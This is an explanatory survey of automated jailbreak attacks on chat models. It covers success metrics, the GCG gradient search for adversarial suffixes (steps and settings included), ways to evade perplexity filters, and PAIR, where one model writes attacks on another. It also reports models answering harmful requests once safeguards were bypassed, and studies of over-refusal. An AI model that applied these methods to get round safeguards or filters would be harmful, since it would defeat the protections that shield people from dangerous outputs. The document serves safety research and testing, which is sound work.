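# Jailbreak Prompts Written by Language Models: Attack Methods, Baselines and Measures of Success

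## What a jailbreak attack is and how its success is counted

A jailbreak prompt is an input that makes a chat model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Developers train large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to be helpful, but also to refuse requests for things like malware or bomb-making instructions. Researchers in this field call a model trained this way "aligned", though the word has a broader meaning elsewhere in AI safety. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker types into the model rather than planting instructions in a web page or email that the model will later read. People wrote the first jailbreak prompts by hand, but researchers have since automated the work, first with mathematical search and then by using one language model to write prompts that attack another.

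### Tokens, probabilities and refusal

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers known as its embedding, and the model's layers transform these vectors step by step. What comes out at the end is a probability for every token in the vocabulary to be the next one. To write a reply, the software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, write as

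$$q(x_{n+1:n+L} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} q(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

where $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens of the prompt and $L$ is the number of tokens in the response. Since the software draws tokens at random, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. A setting called temperature governs how much the replies vary; at zero the software always takes the most probable token.

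This mechanism does not mark any request as forbidden. A model first learns to predict text from the internet, including harmful text, and learns to refuse requests in a later stage of training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) also describes direct preference optimization, a method that needs fewer resources. It omits the reward model and trains the language model directly on triples of a request, a preferred response and a rejected response.

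Suppose a developer wants a model that never shares a pancake recipe. The training data would pair requests for the recipe with polite refusals, or rank a refusal above a recipe. After enough examples, the tokens that open a refusal become very probable when someone asks for the recipe. But the recipe may well still be in the weights, and NIST describes attackers as trying to recover capabilities of this kind.

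The model also learns only a rough boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces needless refusals to harmless cues in the training data that the model comes to associate with refusing, so our model might also decline to discuss the history of pancakes. An attacker can exploit the opposite error, in which the model answers a request it should refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes two prompts that asked the company's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model answered the neutrally worded prompt in full and refused the one whose wording hinted at harm.

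For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training to score the model's output instead of the request's apparent intent. Each response gets a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is $h \cdot s$, so a serious violation gets a reward of zero however helpful it is. In OpenAI's tests, this made models safer on ambiguous requests. It also makes jailbreaks harder to count, because a model trained this way may give a general, harmless answer that is neither a refusal nor what the attacker wanted. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three methods of refusal training on three open models and found that none could spread refusal across many components, keep general ability intact and leave the behavior correctable by small edits at the same time.

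### The search problem

Chao and colleagues state the attacker's task in one line:

$$\text{find } P \text{ such that } \text{JUDGE}(P, R) = 1, \text{ where } R \sim q_T(P)$$

Here $P$ is a prompt, $T$ is the target model (the model under attack), and $R$ is a response sampled from the target. The judge decides whether the prompt and response count as a jailbreak, returning 1 for yes and 0 for no. It can be a rule, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. The attacker can be a person or an algorithm. When a language model writes or revises the prompts, it is called the attacker model.

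An automated attack might target the pancake model with the objective "obtain a pancake recipe". The attacker model receives this objective and writes a prompt. If the target refuses, the judge returns 0, and the attacker model uses its previous prompt, the refusal and the score to write another prompt. This repeats until the judge returns 1 or the budget of queries (prompts sent to the target) runs out. Some attacks instead produce a prompt in a single step, without this feedback, and need the judge only for the final count.

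The formula does not specify what the judge should read. Chao and colleagues show it the prompt and the response. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, show it the response and the original harmful request, because the attacker may have reworded the request beyond recognition. For example, if the rewritten prompt asks for a story about a baker and the target writes one with no quantities in it, the response satisfies the prompt but not the original request.

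The formula also does not require that the target would have refused the plain request. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko include this in their definition, under which the model must refuse the plain request $x$ and then answer the altered request $x'$ unsafely. The control condition in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. They sent 50 harmful requests to three open models with no attack, and a language-model judge counted no successes on Llama 2 or Qwen3, but 24% on Vicuna. Two well-known automated attacks scored 34% on Vicuna under the same judge, only 10 percentage points more than the plain requests.

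### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's weights and can read its internal values. The attacker can therefore use gradients, which measure how a small change to the input vectors would alter the probability of a chosen output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send prompts and read replies, as any customer of a commercial chatbot can. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

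Some services also return the probabilities of the output tokens, and authors disagree about how to classify an attacker who uses them. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) puts such an attacker in a separate gray-box category, while Dashtbani and Dmitrienko count the attacker as black-box. Two "black-box" results may therefore rest on quite different amounts of information.

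White-box methods can still threaten a closed model because prompts sometimes transfer, meaning that a prompt found on one model also works on another. An attacker can search for a prompt on a model with public weights and then try it on the closed model. The success rate varies widely with the receiving model. When Chao and colleagues took prompts that had succeeded against GPT-4 and tried them on other models, 71% worked on Vicuna and none worked on Claude 2.

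### Rewritten requests, suffixes and conversations

The most direct attack is to rewrite the request, keeping its aim but changing the wording or the setting. For example, the attacker might turn a demand for a pancake recipe into a scene in a novel. The result is ordinary prose, and Chao and colleagues call such attacks prompt-level.

An adversarial suffix is text added to the end of an otherwise unchanged request. In this token-level attack, a search algorithm picks the suffix token by token for its effect on the target's output, not for its meaning, so the suffix often looks like gibberish.

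A multi-turn attack spreads the request over a conversation. It might open with harmless questions about flour and frying pans and approach the recipe gradually, building on the target's replies. Many studies exclude such attacks by design. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) allows the attacker to submit each constructed prompt once, with no follow-up, although other models may help write the prompt beforehand. The loop described earlier isn't a multi-turn attack if the target sees each prompt with no memory of the previous ones, even though the attacker and target exchange many messages.

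Gibberish has a weakness, which is that a computer can detect it. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For a text $S$ of $L$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$,

$$\text{Perplexity}(S) = \exp\left\{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p(t_l \mid t_{<l})\right\}$$

where $p(t_l \mid t_{<l})$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading those before it. Take the four-token sentence "Add milk and eggs" and suppose that the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average is 1.04, and the exponential of that is about 2.8, as if the model had been choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens at each step. Now replace "eggs" with a token of probability 0.0001. Its negative logarithm is 9.21, the average rises to 3.0, and the perplexity jumps to 20.

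A defender can reject every prompt whose perplexity exceeds some threshold, but averaging over a long prompt can hide a short suffix. If 180 tokens of normal prose have a perplexity of 10 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 1,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 16. One remedy is to compute perplexity over short windows and judge the prompt by the highest value. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes this method for a related problem, instructions hidden in retrieved emails. According to the same paper, such filters are expected to catch only text that people cannot read, which would exclude a fluent rewritten request. Much of the appeal of language models as attackers is that they write fluent text by default. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also reports that detection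 methods of this type often flag harmless prompts.

### Counting successes

The standard score is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of test requests for which the judge counts the attack as successful. With $D$ as the set of requests and $C$ as the judge's verdict on the attack for request $x$,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}[C(x) = 1]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If a researcher tries 200 requests and the judge counts 84 successes, the ASR is 84/200, or 42%. If the requests are a random sample of their kind, chance alone gives that figure a 95% margin of about seven points either way. With 50 requests, a common number in this literature, the margin doubles to about fourteen.

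The ASR depends on whether it is calculated by request or by response. Suppose the researcher collects five responses to each of the 200 requests, 1,000 in all, and the judge marks 120 responses as unsafe, spread across 84 requests. If one unsafe response is enough for a request to count as a success, the ASR is still 42% by request, but it is 12% by response. *Self-Instruct Few-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) defines both versions. Other papers divide by the number of jailbreak prompts, which is different again if an attack generates several prompts for one request.

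Counting by request rewards persistence. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

As Nguyen, Menon and colleagues point out, an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts, without the attack itself improving. Ninety attempts is a realistic budget, since Chao and colleagues allowed up to that many per request. Real attacks that adapt after each refusal don't make independent attempts, but more attempts still raise their chance of success.

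Asking a model the same question many times can produce a success even without an attack. In the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 2 gave no successful response to any of 50 plain requests on a single try. When they asked each one 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the same kind of language-model judge found at least one success for half of the requests. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes, since picking the best of 100 responses also picks out false positives, and Nguyen and colleagues saw incoherent and unrelated text among the outputs. Still, one refusal is weak evidence that a model will always refuse, and an attack success rate (ASR) means little unless it is reported with the number of attempts and the judge used.

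### Why researchers publish attacks

Researchers present most of this work as testing. Developers need attacks to check whether a safeguard holds, and they need to use the same attacks on every model to compare results. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 could each be broken for less than $300, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the tests. Buyers and regulators would probably not have learned this from the developers' assurances. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, though, and NIST warns that evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can find.

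Developers can also use attacks to train models. In adversarial training, they generate jailbreak prompts, pair each with the response the model should have given, and train the model on the pairs. Yi and colleagues describe a system that alternates between attack and defense, in which an adversarial model writes prompts, the target learns to resist them, and the adversarial model then adapts to the improved target. Automated attackers suit this training well because they can keep producing new examples.

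People who want the harmful answer can use the same methods. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, posed as ordinary users of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four produced feasible information for planning a violent attack, each in under 12 hours. The safeguards triggered every time, but the investigators got past them with common bypass techniques. Widely known methods were evidently enough, so withholding new research papers would not have stopped them.

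Automation makes the problem worse by reducing the skill and labor an attack takes. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which presents a system that turns published attack papers into runnable code, acknowledges this in its impact statement, which also argues for responsible release and cites the benefit of reproducible tests. Some papers withhold part of their material. *ADVERSA* (2026), which tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, reports the results and the broad types of framing that worked but omits the successful prompts, which other researchers can request for replication.

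## 2019 to mid-2023: from hand-written jailbreaks to suffixes found by gradient search

Researchers searched for adversarial text automatically before there were chat models to jailbreak. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for universal triggers, which are short sequences of tokens that push a model toward a chosen output when placed in front of any input. One of their targets was a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. Putting the word "nobody" in front of the second sentence cut the model's accuracy from about 89% to under 1% on pairs where the second sentence does follow from the first.

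An attack on an image can change each pixel slightly, but there is no such thing as a slightly different word. Wallace and colleagues therefore used gradients to estimate the effect of a whole swap. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the trigger token at position $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which is low when the model gives the output the attacker wants, the most promising replacement is the token whose embedding $e'$ minimizes

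$$(e' - e_i)^\top \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}$$

This takes one dot product per token, so the search can cover the whole vocabulary. The software then compares the actual losses of the best few candidates.

Wallace and colleagues also attacked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. A six-token trigger made its smallest version produce explicitly racist statements in 63% of 100 samples, and the same trigger worked on a version three times the size in 58%. This showed that a trigger found on one language model can work on another, though it wasn't a jailbreak, since GPT-2 had no refusal training. The trigger was nonsense, and they suggested that future work look for grammatical ones. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) did so for classifiers, with the stated aim of showing that attacks could be harder to detect.

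Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used a similar search to find out what a model has learned. To test whether a model could tell positive film reviews from negative ones, they added trigger tokens and a blank after each review and had the model fill in the blank. The search improves one trigger position at a time. It uses the gradient to select the $k$ most promising replacements, runs the model with each, and keeps the best. With these prompts, the RoBERTa model classified 91% of reviews correctly, against 85% with a hand-written prompt. The best prompt made no sense to a human reader.

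### One language model questions another

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write test questions because they wanted ones that real users might ask, not nonsense. The target was a 280-billion-parameter chatbot made by prompting DeepMind's Gopher model. Gopher also wrote the questions, and a smaller classifier estimated whether each reply was offensive. The method works on black-box models too.

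Perez and colleagues first gave the question writer a one-line prompt, the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, and sampled half a million questions. The classifier marked 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) as offensive. They then reused the questions that had succeeded, putting some into the prompt as examples in one variant and fine-tuning the question writer on them in another. Both variants raised the share of replies marked offensive.

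Reinforcement learning raised the success rate much further. The question writer earned a reward when the classifier rated the reply as offensive, and over 40% of its questions succeeded. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often worked. The training already included a penalty for drifting from the original model, to prevent this kind of collapse. With a somewhat stronger penalty, the questions were about as effective and as varied as those that paid human testers had written for an earlier dataset.

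Changing the prompt let them test for other harms. When the generated questions requested phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained one, and some were real numbers from the training data. Offensive replies became more common as conversations between the two models went on.

All of these counts depend on classifiers or simple text-matching rules, and Perez and colleagues warn that a flawed classifier can raise false alarms and miss real failures. Their task was also easier than jailbreaking, because any offensive reply counted as a success and the chatbot had a guiding prompt but no refusal training.

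### Hand-written jailbreaks

In 2022 and early 2023, people wrote jailbreaks by hand. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) released 38,961 attacks from the company's testing program. It found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while three other types of model showed no such trend. After ChatGPT's release, users began sharing jailbreaks on social media and sites such as jailbreakchat.com. The best known, DAN, gave the model long instructions for playing a character of that name.

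In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why such prompts work. They call the first "competing objectives". A chat model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Suppose an attacker asks our pancake model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic yes. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it. A refusal rarely follows an enthusiastic yes in its training text, so the most likely continuation is now the recipe.

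Their other reason is mismatched generalization, which means that a model's abilities extend further than its refusal training. For example, GPT-4 probably learned from internet text to read Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Its refusal training is unlikely to have included many requests written in Base64, so the model may decode the request for a recipe and answer it.

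To test these ideas, they tried 30 attack methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests, and labeled the responses by hand. Asking GPT-4 to begin with an enthusiastic opening worked on 22% of requests. Asking it to begin with "Hello!", which doesn't commit the model to anything, worked on 6%. Rules that banned the usual wording of refusals worked on 25%, but when the rules were reversed, the attack worked on none. These comparisons support the theory, though with only 32 requests, the first one compares seven successes with two.

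The Base64 results fit the second idea. The encoded requests succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 but only 3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't understand them, so the more capable model was easier to attack this way. Wei and colleagues conclude that making models larger will not solve the problem by itself, and that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Combinations of simple tricks worked best, with one succeeding on 94% of requests to GPT-4 and 81% of requests to Claude v1.3. For every request, at least one method succeeded on each model. Single prompts were much less consistent. AIM, a popular role-play prompt from jailbreakchat.com, worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 but none to Claude v1.3, whose training seems to have covered harmful role play. Two of the methods already used a language model to assist the attacker. In one, GPT-4 picked out the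 sensitive words in a request so that the attacker could disguise them.

The explanation is still a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' weights or training data, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls their account prominent but says that the specific reasons for these failures remain poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the explanation further by examining whether techniques that a model resists one at a time can succeed together.

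### How GCG searches for a suffix

Writing jailbreaks by hand is slow, and developers can train against any prompt that becomes popular. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (July 2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues automated the trick of getting the target to begin its reply with an enthusiastic yes. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a suffix that makes a yes the most probable opening, instead of asking the target for one.

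For the pancake model, the desired opening might be "Sure, here is a pancake recipe". If $x_{1:n}$ is the whole prompt, including the suffix, and $x^\star_{n+1:n+H}$ are the $H$ tokens of the opening, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

A loss of 3 means that the target would begin this way about 5% of the time, and a loss of 0 means that it always would. Zou and colleagues chose the opening instead of a complete answer because a request has many possible answers, and because they wanted one suffix to work for many requests. The opening repeats the request because, if it were only the word "Sure", the search might find a suffix that changes the subject and gets the target to tell a joke instead.

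The search starts from a meaningless suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and repeats four steps:

1. The software writes each suffix token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to these vectors. This gives a number for every token at every position, which estimates how the loss would respond to putting that token there.
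2. For each position, it shortlists the $k$ tokens with the most negative gradients, which are the ones that promise the largest drop in loss.
3. It builds a batch of $B$ candidate suffixes. Each differs from the current suffix at one randomly chosen position, where a random token from that position's shortlist takes the place of the old one.
4. It runs the model on every candidate to get the exact loss, and the candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix.

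Zou and colleagues used a suffix of 20 tokens, with $k = 256$ and $B = 512$, and ran the search for 500 steps. The shortlists contain 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps at each step, and the software tests about a tenth of them.

These tests are needed because the gradient is a poor predictor of what a token swap will do. It describes the effect of a tiny change to a one-hot vector, but a swap replaces the whole vector. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* that if the gradient were accurate, a shortlist of one swap would be enough.

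This toy example uses invented numbers. The vocabulary has four words, "lamp", "river", "seven" and "often", and the suffix has two positions. The current suffix is "lamp lamp", with a loss of 3.0. We set $k = 2$ and $B = 3$. The third column converts the gradient into a predicted loss.

| Position | New word | Loss predicted from the gradient | Shortlisted? | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | river | 2.1 | yes | 2.8 |
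| 1 | seven | 2.6 | yes | not drawn |
| 1 | often | 3.3 | no | – |
| 2 | river | 2.8 | no | – |
| 2 | seven | 2.3 | yes | 3.3 |
| 2 | often | 2.4 | yes | 1.9 |

The gradient favors "river" in the first position, but the exact loss barely improves. Putting "seven" in the second position looked promising but raises the loss. The best of the three tested candidates is "lamp often", so it becomes the new suffix, and the probability of the desired opening rises from 5% to 15%. The software then computes new gradients and draws a new batch of candidates. If "seven often" has a loss of 0.7, the probability reaches 50% after the second step.

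AutoPrompt chooses a position before looking for replacements, so it would have missed the best swap here if it had chosen the first position. Zou and colleagues describe this as the main difference between the two methods, and found that it mattered a great deal when both methods used the same number of tests.

Our toy vocabulary allows only 16 suffixes, so we could have tried them all. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{89}$ possible suffixes.

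### One suffix for many requests and models

If a suffix works for only one request, the attacker has to run the search again for the next one. GCG can instead optimize a single suffix over many requests, each with its own desired opening. To make the shortlists, it scales the gradients for all the requests to a common length, so that no request dominates, and adds them up. It then chooses the swap with the lowest total loss across the requests. GCG begins with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the current ones, which gave better results than using all of them from the start.

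The same sums can include several models, provided the models divide text into the same tokens. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes across 25 requests and two sizes of Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT's responses. For another suffix, they added two sizes of Guanaco, also an open model. They hoped that suffixes optimized on several models would transfer better to closed models.

### AdvBench and the results

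To measure success, the researchers built a test set called AdvBench. It contains 500 harmful strings, such as threats or false claims, and 500 harmful behaviors, written as instructions. An attack succeeds on a string if the target model outputs it exactly, and on a behavior if the model makes any reasonable attempt to comply. A language model without safety training wrote most of the entries, imitating 100 strings and 50 behaviors that the researchers had written. Judging whether a response is a reasonable attempt can require a person, and many later studies only searched the response for refusal phrases. The 2024 benchmarks were designed to replace this weak test.

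The table gives the results on the two open models that Zou and colleagues attacked directly, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Meta's Llama 2.

| Test | Target | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string | Vicuna | 25% | 88% |
| Exact harmful string | Llama 2 | 3% | 57% |
| Harmful behavior, one suffix per request | Vicuna | 95% | 99% |
| Harmful behavior, one suffix per request | Llama 2 | 45% | 56% |
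| Harmful behavior, shared suffix on new requests | Vicuna | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful behavior, shared suffix on new requests | Llama 2 | 35% | 84% |

In the best-known comparison, GCG produced 88 of 100 exact target strings and AutoPrompt produced 25, but that test resembles a jailbreak less than the others do. The two methods did about equally well at getting Vicuna to comply with harmful instructions, because Vicuna was so easy to attack. GCG's advantage on that task appears mainly on Llama 2, when a single suffix has to work for many requests.

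The results on closed models drew more attention. The paper's introduction reports success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. In the detailed results, the rate was 86.6% for GPT-3.5 but 46.9% for GPT-4, so the 84% figure doesn't apply to both models. Without an attack, the rates were 1.8% for GPT-3.5 and 8.0% for GPT-4.

These rates also allow several attempts per request. Zou and colleagues tried up to four suffixes on each request, one of which joined the other three, and counted a success if any of them worked. The best single suffix from the Vicuna models reached about 34% on both GPT models. For PaLM-2 they also checked eight responses to each prompt, so the 66% allows up to 32 chances per request. Vicuna's training on ChatGPT responses may also have helped the suffixes work on the GPT models, since attacks tend to transfer better between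 a model and others trained on its outputs. This would partly explain why the suffixes worked so rarely on Claude 2.

During the run with four models, transfer to closed models improved for roughly the first half and then declined, although the loss on the open models kept falling. The suffix was probably adapting to peculiarities of those four models. Rewording requests by hand also helped. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5 and got nearly all of them to work.

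All these numbers describe models from 2023. Zou and colleagues shared their findings with the developers before publication and expected their examples to stop working. Results also vary between studies of the same open model. When Li and colleagues reran GCG on Llama 2 and scored it with an automatic judge, they got success rates of 38% with one suffix per request and 27% with a shared suffix, compared with the original 56% and 84%. In their test with one suffix per request, 54% of the suffixes produced exactly the desired opening but only 38% counted as jailbreaks, so a target can begin by agreeing and still not give a harmful answer.

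Li and colleagues raised the 38% to 68% by changing how they calculated the gradient, which took little extra computation. GCG has remained a standard baseline. Chao and colleagues compared their method, PAIR, with it in late 2023, and coding agents have since written successors to GCG.

### Why filters caught the suffixes

*A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) notes that GCG's loss does not reward fluent text. The suffixes are therefore usually gibberish, and within weeks of GCG's publication, two groups had shown that a perplexity filter could catch them.

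In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, so that only the suffix could trigger the filter. On five open models, at most 1% of the GCG prompts passed, and none passed when they measured perplexity in windows of ten tokens.

An attacker who knows about the filter can add fluency to the search. Jain and colleagues did this with the combined loss

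$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}$ is the usual GCG loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$ penalizes high perplexity, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. With $\alpha = 0.1$, almost every prompt passed the simple filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With larger values the attack soon did worse than the plain request. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 helped the attacker somewhat: the success rate rose from 32% to 52%, and the share of prompts that passed a ten-token window rose from 17% to 32%. Still, GCG could not reliably find suffixes that were both fluent and effective.

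The search also took a lot of computation. Jain and colleagues put the original attack at 513,000 model evaluations, which matches 500 steps on two models, with 512 tests and one gradient computation for each model at each step. They argue that a defense is valuable if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs, even if it can't stop an attacker with unlimited resources.

The simple filter wrongly flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter about 9%. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to reject so many legitimate requests, and suggest using the filter to decide which prompts need further checks.

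Alon and Kamfonas (2023) had the same difficulty in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*. They used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 GCG prompts, and nearly 90% scored above 1,000. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher, especially short ones containing code, mathematics or words from other languages. GCG prompts are long because they consist of a full request plus a suffix, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set.

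The same classifier missed all 23 hand-written jailbreaks in that test set because their perplexity was like that of normal text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* similarly reports that a perplexity filter in Google's tests did extremely well against an unreadable attack and poorly against a readable one.

GCG generated suffixes automatically, but they were easy to detect. Hand-written jailbreaks passed the filters but took human effort, so researchers began to look for ways to produce fluent prompts automatically. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that low perplexity had become a de facto constraint on attacks.

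## Late 2023: language models prompted to attack other models

Between September 2023 and January 2024, researchers published at least six automated attacks that produce readable prompts. Most use a language model to write or revise candidate prompts. The attacks differ in how they select candidates to build on and in how much they draw on existing human-written jailbreaks.

### PAIR: one model questions another

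Chao and colleagues published PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) in October 2023. The attacker is an ordinary chat model with special instructions but no extra training, and it needs only the target's replies. The attacker proposes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. If the attempt fails, the attacker tries again. It keeps the full history of prompts, replies and scores, while the target sees each prompt on its own.

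The attacker's instructions explain the task, specify the output format and give examples, with reasons why they might work. There are three versions, built around role play, logical argument and appeals to authority. The attacker must accompany each new prompt with a short assessment of how the previous prompt did. If our pancake model refused to write a scene in which a chef makes pancakes, the assessment might note that the request for a recipe was too obvious, and the next prompt might give the story more plot.

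Chao and colleagues tested these components by removing each one. With Vicuna as the target, the success rate fell from 93% to 76% without the examples and to 87% without the assessment. The second drop could be due to chance, since there were only 100 requests and what appears to be the same full setup scored 88% in the main experiment.

Success also depended on the attacker model. Mixtral, an open model, succeeded on 88% of requests, Vicuna on 78% and GPT-3.5 on 69%, although GPT-3.5 was the largest of the three. Its safety training probably hindered it, and it had more trouble keeping to the required format.

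### Many short conversations

One conversation can get stuck, so PAIR runs $N$ of them in parallel, called streams, for at most $K$ turns each, or at most $N \cdot K$ queries in total. With 90 queries, an attacker could hold a single conversation of 90 turns, make 90 unrelated first attempts, or do something in between. Chao and colleagues settled on 30 streams of three turns.

The method uses many short conversations rather than a few long ones because jailbreaks turned up most often in the first or second turn, with diminishing returns after that. In conversations of more than 50 turns, performance dropped because the attacker kept repeating itself. Despite the method's name, refinement probably contributes less to its success than starting many new conversations. Of the three versions of the attacker's instructions, the role-play version alone could find 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks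 on Vicuna.

### PAIR's success rates and its cost against GCG

The main experiment used Mixtral as the attacker and 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a 2024 benchmark. The judge was Llama Guard, an open classifier that raised few false alarms in a comparison of six judges. GCG needs the target's weights, so it could attack only the two open models directly.

| Target | PAIR: success rate | PAIR: average queries per success | GCG: success rate |
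|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 10.0 | 56% |
| Gemini-Pro | 73% | 23.5 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | – |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | – |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 56.0 | 2% |
| Claude 1 | 3% | 13.7 | – |
| Claude 2 | 0% | – | – |

PAIR worked well on some models but almost never on Llama 2 and Claude, which Chao and colleagues attribute to those models' extensive safety training. For comparison, ten popular templates from jailbreakchat.com averaged a 56% success rate on Vicuna but only 3% on GPT-4. The comparison favored PAIR in one respect, because each template got one attempt per request while PAIR got up to 90.

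The paper's title refers to jailbreaks in twenty queries, but the averages include only the requests on which PAIR succeeded. If each of the 52 failures on GPT-4 used all 90 queries, the average over all requests was about 58.

GCG makes about 256,000 evaluations for each request (500 steps with 512 candidates per step), which is 25,600 times PAIR's average on Vicuna. The difference in running time is much smaller. PAIR took 34 seconds per jailbreak, while GCG took 1.8 hours, roughly 190 times as long. Each PAIR jailbreak cost about three cents, whereas GCG ran on an expensive graphics processor.

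The two ratios differ partly because a PAIR query takes more work than a GCG evaluation. For each evaluation, GCG only computes the probability of a short, fixed opening, using the attacker's own copy of the model. For each PAIR query, the target writes up to 150 tokens, and the attacker and judge models also have to run. But the number of queries matters most against a commercial service, which charges for each one and may block a customer who sends thousands of suspicious prompts.

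PAIR's prompts also got past defenses more often than GCG's. A perplexity filter cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 88% to 81%, and GCG's from 56% to 3%. But on GPT-3.5 the filter stopped two-thirds of PAIR's jailbreaks, so readable prompts do not always pass. SmoothLLM, a defense that checks how the target responds to randomly altered copies of a prompt, reduced PAIR's success rate on Vicuna to 39% and GCG's to 5%. In both tests the attacker had prepared the prompts against an undefended model, and might have done better by searching with the defense switched on.

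PAIR's advantage over GCG was less consistent when prompts were transferred to other models. Among prompts that had worked on Vicuna, 27% of PAIR's and 4% of GCG's also worked on GPT-4. On GPT-3.5, GCG's prompts did slightly better, at 57% compared with 52% for PAIR's.

### TAP: branching and pruning

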